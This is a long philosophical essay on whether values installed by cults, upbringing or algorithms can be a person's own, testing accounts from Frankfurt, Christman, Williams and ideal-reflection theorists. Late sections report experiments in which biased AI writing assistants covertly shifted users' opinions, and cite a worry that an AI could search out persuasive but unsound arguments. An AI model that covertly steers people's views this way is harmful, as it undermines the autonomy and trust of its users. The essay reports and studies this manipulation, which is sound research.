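Ordinary life can have an effect similar to a hypnotist's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of a Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career, treating her own friendships as insignificant. She doesn't make these concessions in exchange for others. She rarely forms interests of her own, and she seems entirely content. On Frankfurt's account, her deference is her own. Watson's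 account doesn't obviously help either, because a thorough upbringing could have shaped her judgment of what makes a good life as well as her habits. It helps only with people like the man who feels guilty about divorce but no longer thinks it wrong.

Frankfurt's integration requirement is a partial check on whether an endorsement was installed along with the value. An influence that adds one value and an endorsement of it usually leaves the rest of a person's outlook in place, and the new value may conflict with that outlook. Some of the Westerners who came out of Chinese prisons wavered for years because beliefs they had acquired there conflicted with their earlier ones. The check is only partial because a new value can fit everything else a person cares about either because it suits them or because the influence changed everything else too.

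### The wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes

Marilyn Friedman's example of the wife raised to obey her husband poses a different problem, because the woman dislikes washing the dishes but wishes she had only obedient desires. On Frankfurt's account, her reluctance is an alien force, like the unwilling addict's craving, and she is most herself when she overcomes it. As Colburn reports, Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance and revised her wish to be obedient.

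The example is persuasive because her upbringing was meant to shape her view of what she should want, and her dislike of the dishes survived it. But surviving isn't enough to make a desire her own, since the unwilling addict's craving also survives everything he does to get rid of it. Someone who defends the woman's dislike but not the addict's craving needs to find a further difference between them.

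One possible difference is how well each desire fits with the rest of what the person cares about. Perhaps the wife is tired, would like an hour to read, and thinks it unfair when her brother treats his own wife as a servant. Her reluctance then fits with much else in her life, while the addict's craving fits with almost nothing in his. Friedman has proposed an account of this kind, in which desires of different orders should be integrated and higher-order desires don't automatically have authority over lower-order ones. If the wife cares deeply about obedience for religious reasons, and only her reluctance to do the dishes conflicts with it, the same account might favour her obedience.

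In her later work, Friedman accepts that a woman can autonomously choose a subservient role if, on reflection, it expresses what she really cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a threshold view, on which such a woman is autonomous but less so than one who rejects norms that devalue her autonomy. Andrea Westlund suggests another requirement, that the woman be answerable to other people for her commitment. On this view, the Deferential Wife's "yes" carries more weight if she can respond when a friend asks why her own career should count for nothing. Asking her this seems sensible, but it assumes that people's answers reflect what they value.

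### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues reported an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. Three times out of fifteen, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, or 26% when the researchers included people who later said they had suspected something. In the other cases, people explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

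The researchers called this effect choice blindness. Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so in 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried it with moral opinions. They asked 160 people to rate, on a paper survey, how far they agreed with various moral statements. A concealed flap on the clipboard then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor everyone's email might now appear to have agreed that governments should be allowed to.

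When the experimenters asked people to read out and explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and 53% argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of their original answer. People with stronger opinions noticed reversals more often, but about a third of reversals went unnoticed even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale.

In 2018, Strandberg and colleagues used political opinions to test whether people accept altered answers only to be polite or to avoid looking careless. If so, their views should return to normal after the conversation. In experiments with 140 and 232 people, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again, both later in the session and a week afterwards, their views had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who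 had also given arguments for those answers.

Asking a person why they endorse a value may therefore strengthen the endorsement, or even help create it. An interviewer who wants to know whether Finley endorses the love of jazz should get an answer, without suggesting one, before asking for reasons.

### How far the experiments apply to deep values

Other researchers have found the effect outside Sweden, but with some differences. In Argentina, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to political statements, both in person and online, and many accepted the changes. However, they were less confident in the altered answers than in the unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed anything wrong. Their voting intentions also didn't change, unlike those in an earlier Swedish experiment. So people may retain some trace of their real opinion while defending another.

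Better questions also help people notice the swaps. In a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, interviewers helped people carefully recall how they had chosen between photographs. These people noticed 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% for people without that help. Much of the blindness may therefore come from answering quickly rather than from lacking an opinion to report.

None of these experiments tried to convince parents that they had said they didn't care about their children, and it is hard to imagine the trick working. Many people first think about email surveillance when they see it on a survey, and their opinion depends heavily on their beliefs about crime and governments. The results apply best to values that are recent, vague or seldom discussed. They would apply to Finley a few weeks after the first video, but much less to the woman who has prized honesty all her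 life.

### What a yes and a no are worth

Suppose 100 people hold a value and 80 of them endorse it. We ask each person one quick question about whether they endorse it. Of the 80 who do, 76 say yes. Of the 20 who don't, 12 also say yes, because they have never thought about it or want to seem consistent.

| | Endorse the value | Do not endorse it | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
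| Say yes | 76 | 12 | 76 in 88, or 86% |
| Say no | 4 | 8 | 8 in 12, or 67% |

Before asking, we would give anyone in the group an 80% chance of endorsing the value. A yes raises this only to 86%, while a no lowers it to 33%, so in this example we learn far more from a no. Now suppose we ask more carefully, on several calm occasions and in different words, and only 4 of the 20 people who don't endorse the value still say yes. Then 76 of the 80 people who say yes are right, or 95%. The numbers are invented, but we will always learn little from a yes if people who don't endorse a value say yes nearly as often as people who do.

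Even a reliable yes is poor evidence about where a value came from. People endorse much of what their parents taught them and much of what they worked out for themselves. If they endorse both equally often, a yes doesn't change the odds that the value came from someone else. In a cult that punishes doubt, members might endorse the cult's values more often than other people endorse values they chose freely. A yes would then slightly raise the chance that the cult installed the value.

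A no is better evidence that something is wrong, because it shows that the value conflicts with something else in the person. It doesn't show which of the two came from outside. The lawyer who wishes she cared less about pleasing her parents may be rejecting a value that they installed. The wife in Friedman's example rejects her own reluctance because of a standard she got from her upbringing, so we should ask where both the standard and the reluctance came from.

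## Telling the person where the value came from

Suppose Finley learns that the platform kept serving jazz videos because they tend to hook people with few strong tastes. We can then apply the disclosure test by asking again whether Finley stands by the love of jazz. Finley may have said yes before because of a mistaken story, such as "I've always had an ear for music", and can now answer without it. John Christman, a philosopher who works on autonomy, applies a similar test to anything a person cares about. Raymond Geuss and Bernard Williams discuss a narrower one, for beliefs that support people in power.

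### Christman's test

Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's 1991 account of autonomy. On this account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational, and free of self-deception.

This version of the test can reject values that people got from strict parents. Suppose a mother makes her daughter practise the piano for two hours a day, and the girl fights her over it for years. At forty the daughter loves music. She resisted the process that gave her this love, so the love seems to fail the test. In the later essay *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks instead how she would regard the value now, given how it developed. She can think that her mother was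 far too strict and still accept the love of music that resulted.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes a fuller version from 2009. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a basic value if:

1. She is able to form effective intentions to act on it.
2. She has the general capacity to reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
3. If she reflected on it at length, in a variety of conditions and in light of how it came about, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
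4. Nothing would distort that reflection.

Christman calls the reaction in the third condition alienation. An alienated person feels constrained by the value, as if by an outside force, and wants to get rid of it. Not being alienated is less demanding than Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, because someone can have mixed feelings about a value without being alienated from it. Christman's condition also differs from Colburn's test for covert influence, which concerns whether the explanation of a preference would still hold if the person knew that explanation.

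Quante objects that Christman does not settle how much alienation is too much. The lawyer who wishes she cared less about pleasing her parents is somewhat alienated from that motive, but she still functions well. If only deep alienation counts, she passes the test, and so does almost everyone who is not in crisis. If mild alienation counts too, the test becomes about as demanding as the wholeheartedness requirement it was meant to replace.

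A review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a different worry. Because the reflection is hypothetical, a man who has never asked himself how to live can count as fully autonomous. Other people could also decide on his behalf that he would have approved of his values, which is hard to reconcile with Christman's wish to let people speak for themselves. We can avoid part of this problem by telling the man where his values came from and listening to his answer.

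### Beliefs that support the people who taught them

Geuss's and Williams's test comes from critical theory, a tradition of social criticism that draws on Marx and Freud. According to *Ideal Speech* in the London Review of Books, Geuss finds three ways in Jürgen Habermas's work to free people from an illusory belief. A critic can show them that the belief is false, that it has an origin they would not accept on reflection, or that it has consequences they would not accept.

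The appeal to origins is the least clear of these. A critic of Habermas in The New York Review of Books points out that a set of beliefs can help sustain an injustice even if none of them is false, for instance by drawing attention away from it. The critic also finds it unclear how the way we acquired a belief could make it false.

Williams's version doesn't require the belief to be false. Aytac (2022) explains in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that, for Williams, people's acceptance of a justification for power should not be produced by that same power. Suppose a king's schools teach that kings rule by divine right, and his subjects say they accept his rule for that reason. Their acceptance doesn't independently support his rule, because he would have it however badly he ruled. Williams asks whether they would give up the belief if they understood how they came to hold it.

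Another version of the test is about what the person would accept if their past had been different. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes the question as whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they had not been subject to force. A value can fail this version and still survive when the person learns where it came from. For example, a woman might learn that she would never have come to believe in elections if her government's schools had not taught her to, and still find that she has excellent reasons to believe in them.

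### The kidnapped revolutionary

Christman gives the example of a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activity only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she has since repressed. Let's add that her kidnappers belonged to the movement, that she values equality for its own sake, and that she believes the movement's leaders deserve obedience. We could apply the tests to her as follows:

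1. **Find out what happened.** If the police invented the kidnapping to turn her against her friends, her reaction tells us nothing. We also need to know whether the torture really was the only cause, or whether she had sympathised with the movement before.
2. **Check that she can reflect.** Christman excludes reflection under drugs that prevent concentration, under torture or intimidation, or after an education that left little chance to raise questions. So we should not ask her in the movement's safe house.
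3. **Tell her, and ask about one value at a time.** She does not have to step outside her whole personality. She can judge her devotion to equality by her love of her family, her sense of fairness and whatever else she still trusts.
4. **Separate the value from its history.** She will be horrified by the torture. But the test is whether, knowing about it, she wants to be rid of her concern for equality.
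5. **Ask again later.** She may reject everything connected with the movement in the first week and feel differently after a year.
6. **Ask separately about the leaders.** Their authority is what the critical theory test covers. If her only reason to obey them came from what they did to her, she has no reason left.

She may well give different answers to steps 4 and 6. Perhaps she has spent ten years among badly paid farm workers and now cares about equality because of what she saw there. She could keep that value and never take another order from the leaders. Her concern for equality would still be installed, in that it began with the torture, but she would endorse it knowing how it began.

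### Whether a bad origin is a reason to drop a value

The woman might instead think that she should stop valuing equality because torture is a terrible way to acquire a value. Philosophers who make "debunking" arguments try to explain when this kind of reasoning is right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from Richard Joyce. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that someone gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. His belief may still be true, but he has lost his justification for it.

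We can put this in terms of odds. The odds that a claim is true, given that someone believes it, are

odds before considering the belief × P(belief | true) / P(belief | false)

The pill would have made the man believe in Australian baobabs whether or not there were any, so the fraction is 1 and his belief adds nothing to the evidence. Debunkers make the same argument about values. Natural selection led our ancestors to care for their own children because those who did left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not caring for one's children is good. So our conviction that it is good is no evidence that it is. Sharon Street similarly argues that if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, evolution could have led us to them only by an extraordinary coincidence.

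The argument works less well for upbringing, because parents, unlike pills, can know something about which values are good. Suppose they have seen what lies do to people, and so are twice as likely to teach their daughter honesty if it is good as if it is not. The fraction is then 2, and her even odds that honesty is good become two to one. Parents who teach their children whatever the neighbours will admire give them no such evidence.

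A debunking argument also affects only part of a terminal value. On Mele's definition, the honest woman is drawn to honesty and believes it to be good. The argument could take away her justification for the belief, but being drawn to honesty is not a claim that needs justifying. And if Street is right that values depend on people's attitudes, there may be no fact independent of those attitudes for her belief to get wrong. Dale and Saad make a comparison with etiquette. We know that table manners would be different if history had gone differently, but we don't conclude that we are mistaken about which fork to use.

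The argument's scope also matters. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use it against egoism but exempt universal benevolence, which they think evolution does not explain so easily. An argument against one value leaves us others to judge by, while an argument against all values at once leaves none. Some philosophers reject the broader argument because it would also discredit many of our other beliefs. It also would not help us tell Elsa's love of jazz from Daniel's, because it would count equally against both.

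### Williams and Srinivasan on history

Perhaps we could trust a value because it has a good history. Srinivasan considers this question for whole outlooks in *Whistling a Thin Tune*, a critical essay on Williams. For Williams, history vindicates an outlook if people who held the earlier view and people who hold the later one both have reason to see the change as an improvement. He thought physics meets this standard. Einstein's theory explains the evidence that supported Newton's and treats Newton's as a special case, so a follower of Newton had good reason to welcome it.

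Bernard Williams doubted that our liberal ethics prevailed by winning an argument. Liberals who believed in equal rights replaced the defenders of the *ancien régime*, the hierarchical order of France before the Revolution. To have won an argument, the liberals would have needed to share some aim with their opponents that equality served better, and Williams doubted that there was one. We can say that the aristocrats were wrong, but only by standards they rejected. Williams thought that this said little, and he wondered whether it was worth saying.

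None of this troubled Williams. He thought that we never chose our outlook from a neutral position, and that we can regard it as fully ours because the history that made it also made us. That may reassure the honest woman, but a cult that raised Elsa from birth would also have made both her and her outlook, so the same thought could reassure her. To distinguish her case from an ordinary upbringing, Williams would need something like his test about power.

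Srinivasan thinks he used a double standard, comparing modern physics only with earlier physics but liberalism with its most distant rivals. Someone who consults an oracle instead of the laws of physics may have no reason, by his own standards, to regard modern science as progress. And liberals who supported empire did have reason, by their own standards, to regard anti-imperialist liberalism as progress. Science and ethics both fail the test if every rival has to be persuadable, but some ethical changes pass if one persuadable rival is enough.

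Srinivasan then sets out a reply that Williams dismissed. On an "externalist" view of knowledge, we can know something if our way of forming beliefs leads to the truth, even if we couldn't prove this to people who reason differently. Wittgenstein, writing around 1950, imagined a tribe who believed that people sometimes went to the moon. He said that they were wrong and that we knew it, even though we would have agreed with them if we had grown up there. We had what Srinivasan calls good "genealogical luck". Someone raised to think that all people matter equally could likewise know that they do, while admitting that her upbringing was luck.

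The reasoning is circular because we use our outlook to certify our outlook. Srinivasan replies that on this view such reasoning is legitimate only if the outlook is reliable. She also finds it more satisfying if the outlook can explain why other people disagree. She does not claim to have proved the externalist right, only that we may have nothing better. A lucky person and an unlucky one can give the same answer, which is a problem for the disclosure test. The revolutionary could say that she was fortunate to meet her kidnappers because they opened her eyes.

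An origin can also count in a value's favour. Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, examines Williams's account of why people value truth for its own sake. People need information about dangers and opportunities, and no one can be everywhere, so they have to pool what they know. The pooled information is useful only if contributors are careful and sincere, and they are more reliable if they care about truth even when lying would benefit them. A woman who hears this account learns that her terminal value exists because it is useful. She has no reason to drop it, and if she began telling the truth only when it was useful, she would lose the benefit.

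### Dropping a good value and approving of indoctrination

Telling someone where a value came from can lead them to reject a value worth keeping. A man who has welcomed refugees into his home for years might learn that his parents taught him to do so because it impressed their church, and stop in disgust. His parents' vanity doesn't change what refugees need. By Christman's test, he has made no mistake, because the test concerns whether a value is his own, and he really is alienated from this one. We can call it a mistake only by some other standard, such as what is good or what he would value with full information.

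Reflection can also damage a sound commitment. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering how much her relationship is worth to her. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, her partner may be badly shaken. Similarly, a person can start to doubt one of his own values simply because he has examined it.

Sometimes the standards a person uses to examine their values were themselves installed. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to someone else. His Christian upbringing leads him to describe his feelings as friendly concern, although he breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of losing her. If we had asked Jude to examine his love for Sue, he might have disowned it, and we would have rejected his love instead of the standards he judged it by.

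The opposite error is to accept a convert's approval of her own indoctrination. Elsa might hear exactly what the cult did and answer, "I was closed-minded, and only the drugs could have opened my ears." Structural accounts consider only her present psychology, so under them the disclosure matters only if it changes her attitudes. Philosophers who put more weight on reasoning disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view that someone whose education left her unable to question her own attitudes would be governed by her "programmers".

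Christman's ban on distorted reflection is meant for such cases, but it is easy to misuse. If we treat Elsa's approval of the cult as proof that her reflection is distorted, no convert can pass the test, and we have only repeated our own opinion of cults. We need evidence of distortion that doesn't depend on her answer. We could ask whether she can state the best case against the cult, whether she has changed her mind about anything else since she left, and what she would lose by saying no.

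Some converts would do well on these questions. A few of the Westerners who came home from Chinese prisons in the 1950s lived by their captors' ethical principles for years afterwards. They knew how they had acquired those principles, they were far from the guards, and their neighbours disapproved. It would be hard to find better real conditions for disclosure, and stubborn to deny that these people endorsed the principles they had kept.

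### What happened when researchers told people

Experiments with AI writing assistants come close to testing disclosure directly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text supporting one side. People with the assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph supporting that side, and were also more likely to hold that view afterwards, according to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*.

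*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two later experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in all. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some received autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they began. The suggestions moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or almost an eighth of its range. This is roughly the shift that Hackenburg and colleagues' AI produced by arguing openly in a single conversation. The list had less effect than the suggestions. Opinions shifted even among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested text.

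In the other experiment, Mor Naaman and colleagues recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side, and neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift.

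These people did not necessarily endorse their new opinions with full knowledge of the cause. Most participants thought that the suggestions were balanced and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Someone who is told that the assistant was biased can accept this and still think it didn't affect her, in which case she has learned nothing about the origin of her own opinion. The debriefing also came minutes before the survey, whereas Christman asks for sustained reflection in a variety of conditions.

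Interviews in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) help explain this reaction. Participants wrote film reviews with a biased assistant, and those whose opinion matched the suggestions did not notice the bias until the researchers told them. One had assumed the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad. Another became more negative halfway through and said the review would have been kinder without the suggestions. So people can sometimes recognise the influence, at least when they remember having a different opinion.

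A writer may also be right that she never accepted an idea she disagreed with. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but that the assistant determined which ideas they got to consider. If a writer has read five good arguments for fracking and none against, telling her about the bias leaves her with the same five arguments. She may reasonably keep her opinion until she hears the opposing ones. A fuller disclosure would include the arguments the assistant left out.

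Disclosure might also come too late to undo the influence on someone's thinking. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports a similar problem with fake videos, which continued to influence viewers who had been warned. Changing how people see the assistant from the start may do more. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on an AI that the researchers presented as having values. But relying on it less may not be enough if reading its suggestions affects even people who reject them all.

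The researchers don't know why the opinions shifted. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or just had the assistant's arguments fresh in their minds. If they inferred their opinions from their essays, showing them which sentences came from the assistant should help. If the arguments were just fresh in their minds, waiting a month might help more. The experiments measured only short-term effects on opinions about policy, not on terminal values.

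A stronger test would use the answers people gave weeks earlier. A researcher could show each writer her old and new answers, tell her how much people without the assistant had changed theirs, and ask which answer she stands by. She would then be judging a change in her own opinion, which a general warning about bias doesn't let her do.

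## Asking what the person would value after ideal reflection

In the disclosure test, a person learns where a value came from, but nothing else about them changes. They may still have other facts wrong, be unable to picture a different life, or cling to the value out of an old fear. Several writers have asked what a person would value after ideal reflection, with full information, clear reasoning and enough time. Most of them wanted to define what is good for someone, not to detect outside influence. But each proposal describes a way to improve a person's judgment, so we can ask whether the person would still hold a suspect value afterward.

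### Four ways to idealize a person

Richard Brandt's 1979 version comes closest to something a person could try. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, someone repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind, without anyone praising or condemning what they want. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, the treatment mainly targets associations left over from childhood.

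Velleman recounts in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that Brandt advised an imaginary Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles to ask which job he would prefer after repeatedly reminding himself of the relevant facts. Suppose the professor hesitates only because his parents spoke of Harvard in hushed voices. Whenever he felt the pull to stay, he could remind himself that his work and colleagues would be just as good in Los Angeles. If the pull fades, it probably came from his parents' awe. If it stays, we learn less, because the conditioning may be too strong for the facts to undo.

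*Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that the treatment separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The treatment could also destroy good values. A nurse who vividly relived her worst shifts every evening might stop wanting to help patients, though she had learned nothing new about whether they deserved help.

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), treats the idealised person as an adviser instead. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with perfect reasoning about means, and calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to take A's place. In Railton's example, Lonnie is ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows both, so he would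 want Lonnie to want clear drinks.

We ask A+, the informed version of A, what he would want for A because so much knowledge would change what he wants for himself. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self's wish to do mathematics is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

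Elsa-Plus would know what the cult's drugs did and how Elsa's life would go with and without jazz. She might still want Elsa to keep loving it, since it harms nobody and Elsa enjoys it. Railton's test therefore detects values that are bad for a person, whatever their origin. Lonnie later acquires a desire that he neither planned nor assessed, but that Lonnie-Plus would approve of. He buys a 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better after drinking it. Over several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without learning why. Railton expects experience to correct many of our wants in this way, but he warns that culture also creates "a vast potential for the inculcation of wants at variance with interests".

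For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal condition for reflection is full imaginative acquaintance, which requires an accurate sense of what each option would be like but not knowledge of every fact about it. In Friedman's example, a wife wishes she had only obedient desires. Lewis would have her imagine in detail both decades of obedience and decades in a marriage of equals, then ask whether she still wants to want to obey. Her wish stands under Frankfurt's account without this exercise, which might lead her to give it up. But if her upbringing also shaped what appeals to her in imagination, she may keep the wish. Lewis conceded that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would be values if we had different dispositions.

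Yudkowsky (2004) made the fourth proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, as a goal for an extremely advanced AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and decides on box A. The diamond is in box B, so box B is his "volition". Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes agreed. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips.

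Requiring agreement would filter out a value that only one cult teaches, but not one that nearly every upbringing installs. The condition that we be the people we wish we were would free the lawyer from her urge to please her parents, but it would also remove the obedient wife's reluctance to wash the dishes, which may be her only resistance to her upbringing.

Fred's case is easy because he wanted the diamond all along and was only wrong about how to get it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, suspects that such cases make ideal reflection look simpler than it is. Correcting a mistake about means doesn't change a person's terminal values, but to find out whether a terminal value would survive reflection, we have to allow reflection to change it.

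### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In 1994 David Sobel argued that nobody could know what all of a person's possible lives would be like. His *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) restates the argument using first kisses as an example. An adviser who needs to know what each of someone's possible first kisses would be like can experience one, and perhaps remember it perfectly. But she can't then experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody.

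We could imagine that the adviser forgets each life before she starts the next. The writer Gwern, who summarises the debate in *Against utilitarianism*, calls her an "amnesia" agent. She might judge the same life differently at different times, so we would need some way to combine her judgments.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a "birds-eye point of view" over all our possible lives, and doubts that it makes sense. Norlin (1995) explains why, using a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity. Someone can compare two flavours of ice cream because trying them doesn't change her tastes. But to appreciate either life fully, she would have to be the kind of person who leads it. An adviser who could become both might have no character of her own left on which to base a preference.

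Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that we could require the adviser to know less, such as only what the person is capable of knowing. Brandt already required only knowledge of established facts (Murphy 1999). Gwern describes two further replies. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can assess a life without taking up its point of view, and Stephen Campbell accepts a rough ranking of lives because we can't compare even ice creams perfectly.

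A rough ranking is often enough to investigate one value. To find out whether Elsa would give up jazz, we only need to compare a few lives she might plausibly lead. The objection is more serious for values that affect how a person sees everything else. A nun who tries to imagine a secular life may picture her own life with the prayers missing, and a secular woman may picture convent life as her own with prayers added. Neither could reliably say which life she would choose if she understood both.

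### Why anyone should listen to their informed self

Even if a fully informed self is possible, the actual person may see no reason to listen to it. In Norlin's account of Rosati's argument, a tactless woman's fully informed self needs empathy to understand how her remarks hurt her friends. If the woman has no empathy herself, she may care as little about what that self wants for her as someone who hates chocolate cares what an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would order.

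Shemmer's example is a man whose informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The informed self now wants the man to convert too, and the man thinks this would be unreasonable. Shemmer suggests that the informed self must be able to justify its advice, at least in principle, to someone whom the man has good reason to trust. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the informed self was supposed to define what is good for the man.

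By that standard, an informed self has authority over the man if it has found a mistake in his reasoning, but not if it has merely been converted. Rosati herself accepts something similar. According to Shemmer, she thinks we can give weight to an informed self whose standpoint addresses the concerns that made us want advice. For example, a woman who wonders whether her devotion to a movement rests on lies wants to know what she would think without them. An informed self can help her even if its other tastes are strange.

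The philosopher David Enoch asks why, if a person's own desires make something good for them, we should improve those desires before using them to decide what is good for that person. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to repair it.

Sobel answers that a desire formed in ignorance is for something as the person wrongly imagines it, while a desire that survives an accurate picture of its object is more truly a desire for that object. Cleaning someone's palate between ice creams similarly helps them find their favourite flavour without anyone deciding in advance which flavour that should be. He still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being, despite his own earlier objection to them.

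This is a good reason to idealize when an influence has given someone a false picture of something, as recruiters might do when they describe life in their movement. It helps less with Sweet Sally, who accurately pictures killing George and still wants to do it.

### When the order of arguments decides the result

A person reflecting must consider arguments one after another, and the order may determine the result. Suppose a man is reconsidering his loyalty to the religion he grew up in. His commitment starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and he will stay if it ends above 0.5. Argument A closes half the gap between his current commitment and 1. Argument B halves his current commitment.

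| | Start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

He leaves if he hears A first and stays if he hears B first, though he hears the same two arguments either way. Averaging the two results gives 0.5, exactly where he started. More reflection doesn't help either. If he keeps alternating between A and B, his commitment ends up at about 2/3 after each A and 1/3 after each B, so the answer depends on when he stops.

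Order doesn't always matter in this way. Suppose a detective gives even odds that the butler is guilty. One clue triples the odds, which alone would raise her probability of guilt to 0.75. Another divides them by three, which alone would lower it to 0.25. These are the same shifts that A and B alone produce in the man. But both clues together return her to 0.5 in either order, because she multiplies the odds each time. The man's arguments don't combine like this. A affects him more when his commitment is low, perhaps because an appeal to loyalty works best on someone who already feels disloyal.

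Railton suggests we could work out what A+ would want by adding up the effects of many small changes in belief. He admits this assumes the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he calls a big "if". If the detective's result depended on the order of her clues, she would know she had made a mistake, because the butler is either guilty or not. The man may have no such fact to check his commitment against. Unless his religion is good or bad for him independently of what he would conclude, we can't say either order misled him.

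### Several ideal selves

Carlsmith argues that a person may have many ideal selves, with no privileged way to choose among them. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something he has no concept for, and it warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can see what is good about the puppies, but he can't tell whether this being has found something precious or has become an alien whose wishes no longer concern him.

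The same difficulty arises with smaller changes. One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose an altruist learns that the novel would change her too. She has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. She may go on calling it brainwashing unless she reads it, after which she will think it opened her eyes.

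We can't settle such questions from the facts alone, because facts don't establish why a calm hour is a better time to judge than a passionate one, or how far to give up an intuition for the sake of a simple principle. Letting the altruist use whatever kind of reflection she already trusts may not settle them either, since she may trust several kinds that disagree, or one that would keep her ignorant. We also can't ask which kind she would choose after ideal reflection, since we don't yet know what that is. If we accept any procedure that people approve of after going through it, we may have to accept the one used by Elsa's cult.

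Carlsmith still thinks ideal selves can be useful. Hardly any of his ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he would be making a mistake if he wanted to. When they disagree with each other, he treats them as advisers and thinks the choice is his. A friend was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, no matter how good the procedure that produced it had seemed.

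In practice, we should imagine several reasonable kinds of reflection instead of looking for the best one. If Elsa would give up jazz under nearly all of them, we have good evidence that the cult left her with a value she would reject. If she would give it up under about half, ideal reflection doesn't settle whether she would keep her love of jazz, and it would be dishonest to report only the half we liked.

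### Arguments that persuade without being sound

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, worries that reflection is open to manipulation. Some unsound arguments persuade people, and a skilled persuader or an AI could search for them. He compares these arguments to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a machine-learning system fail. Dai also suspects that people's values make sense only in a small range of situations and are almost random outside it. Ideal reflection would have people consider lives and worlds that nobody has experienced, which are far outside that range.

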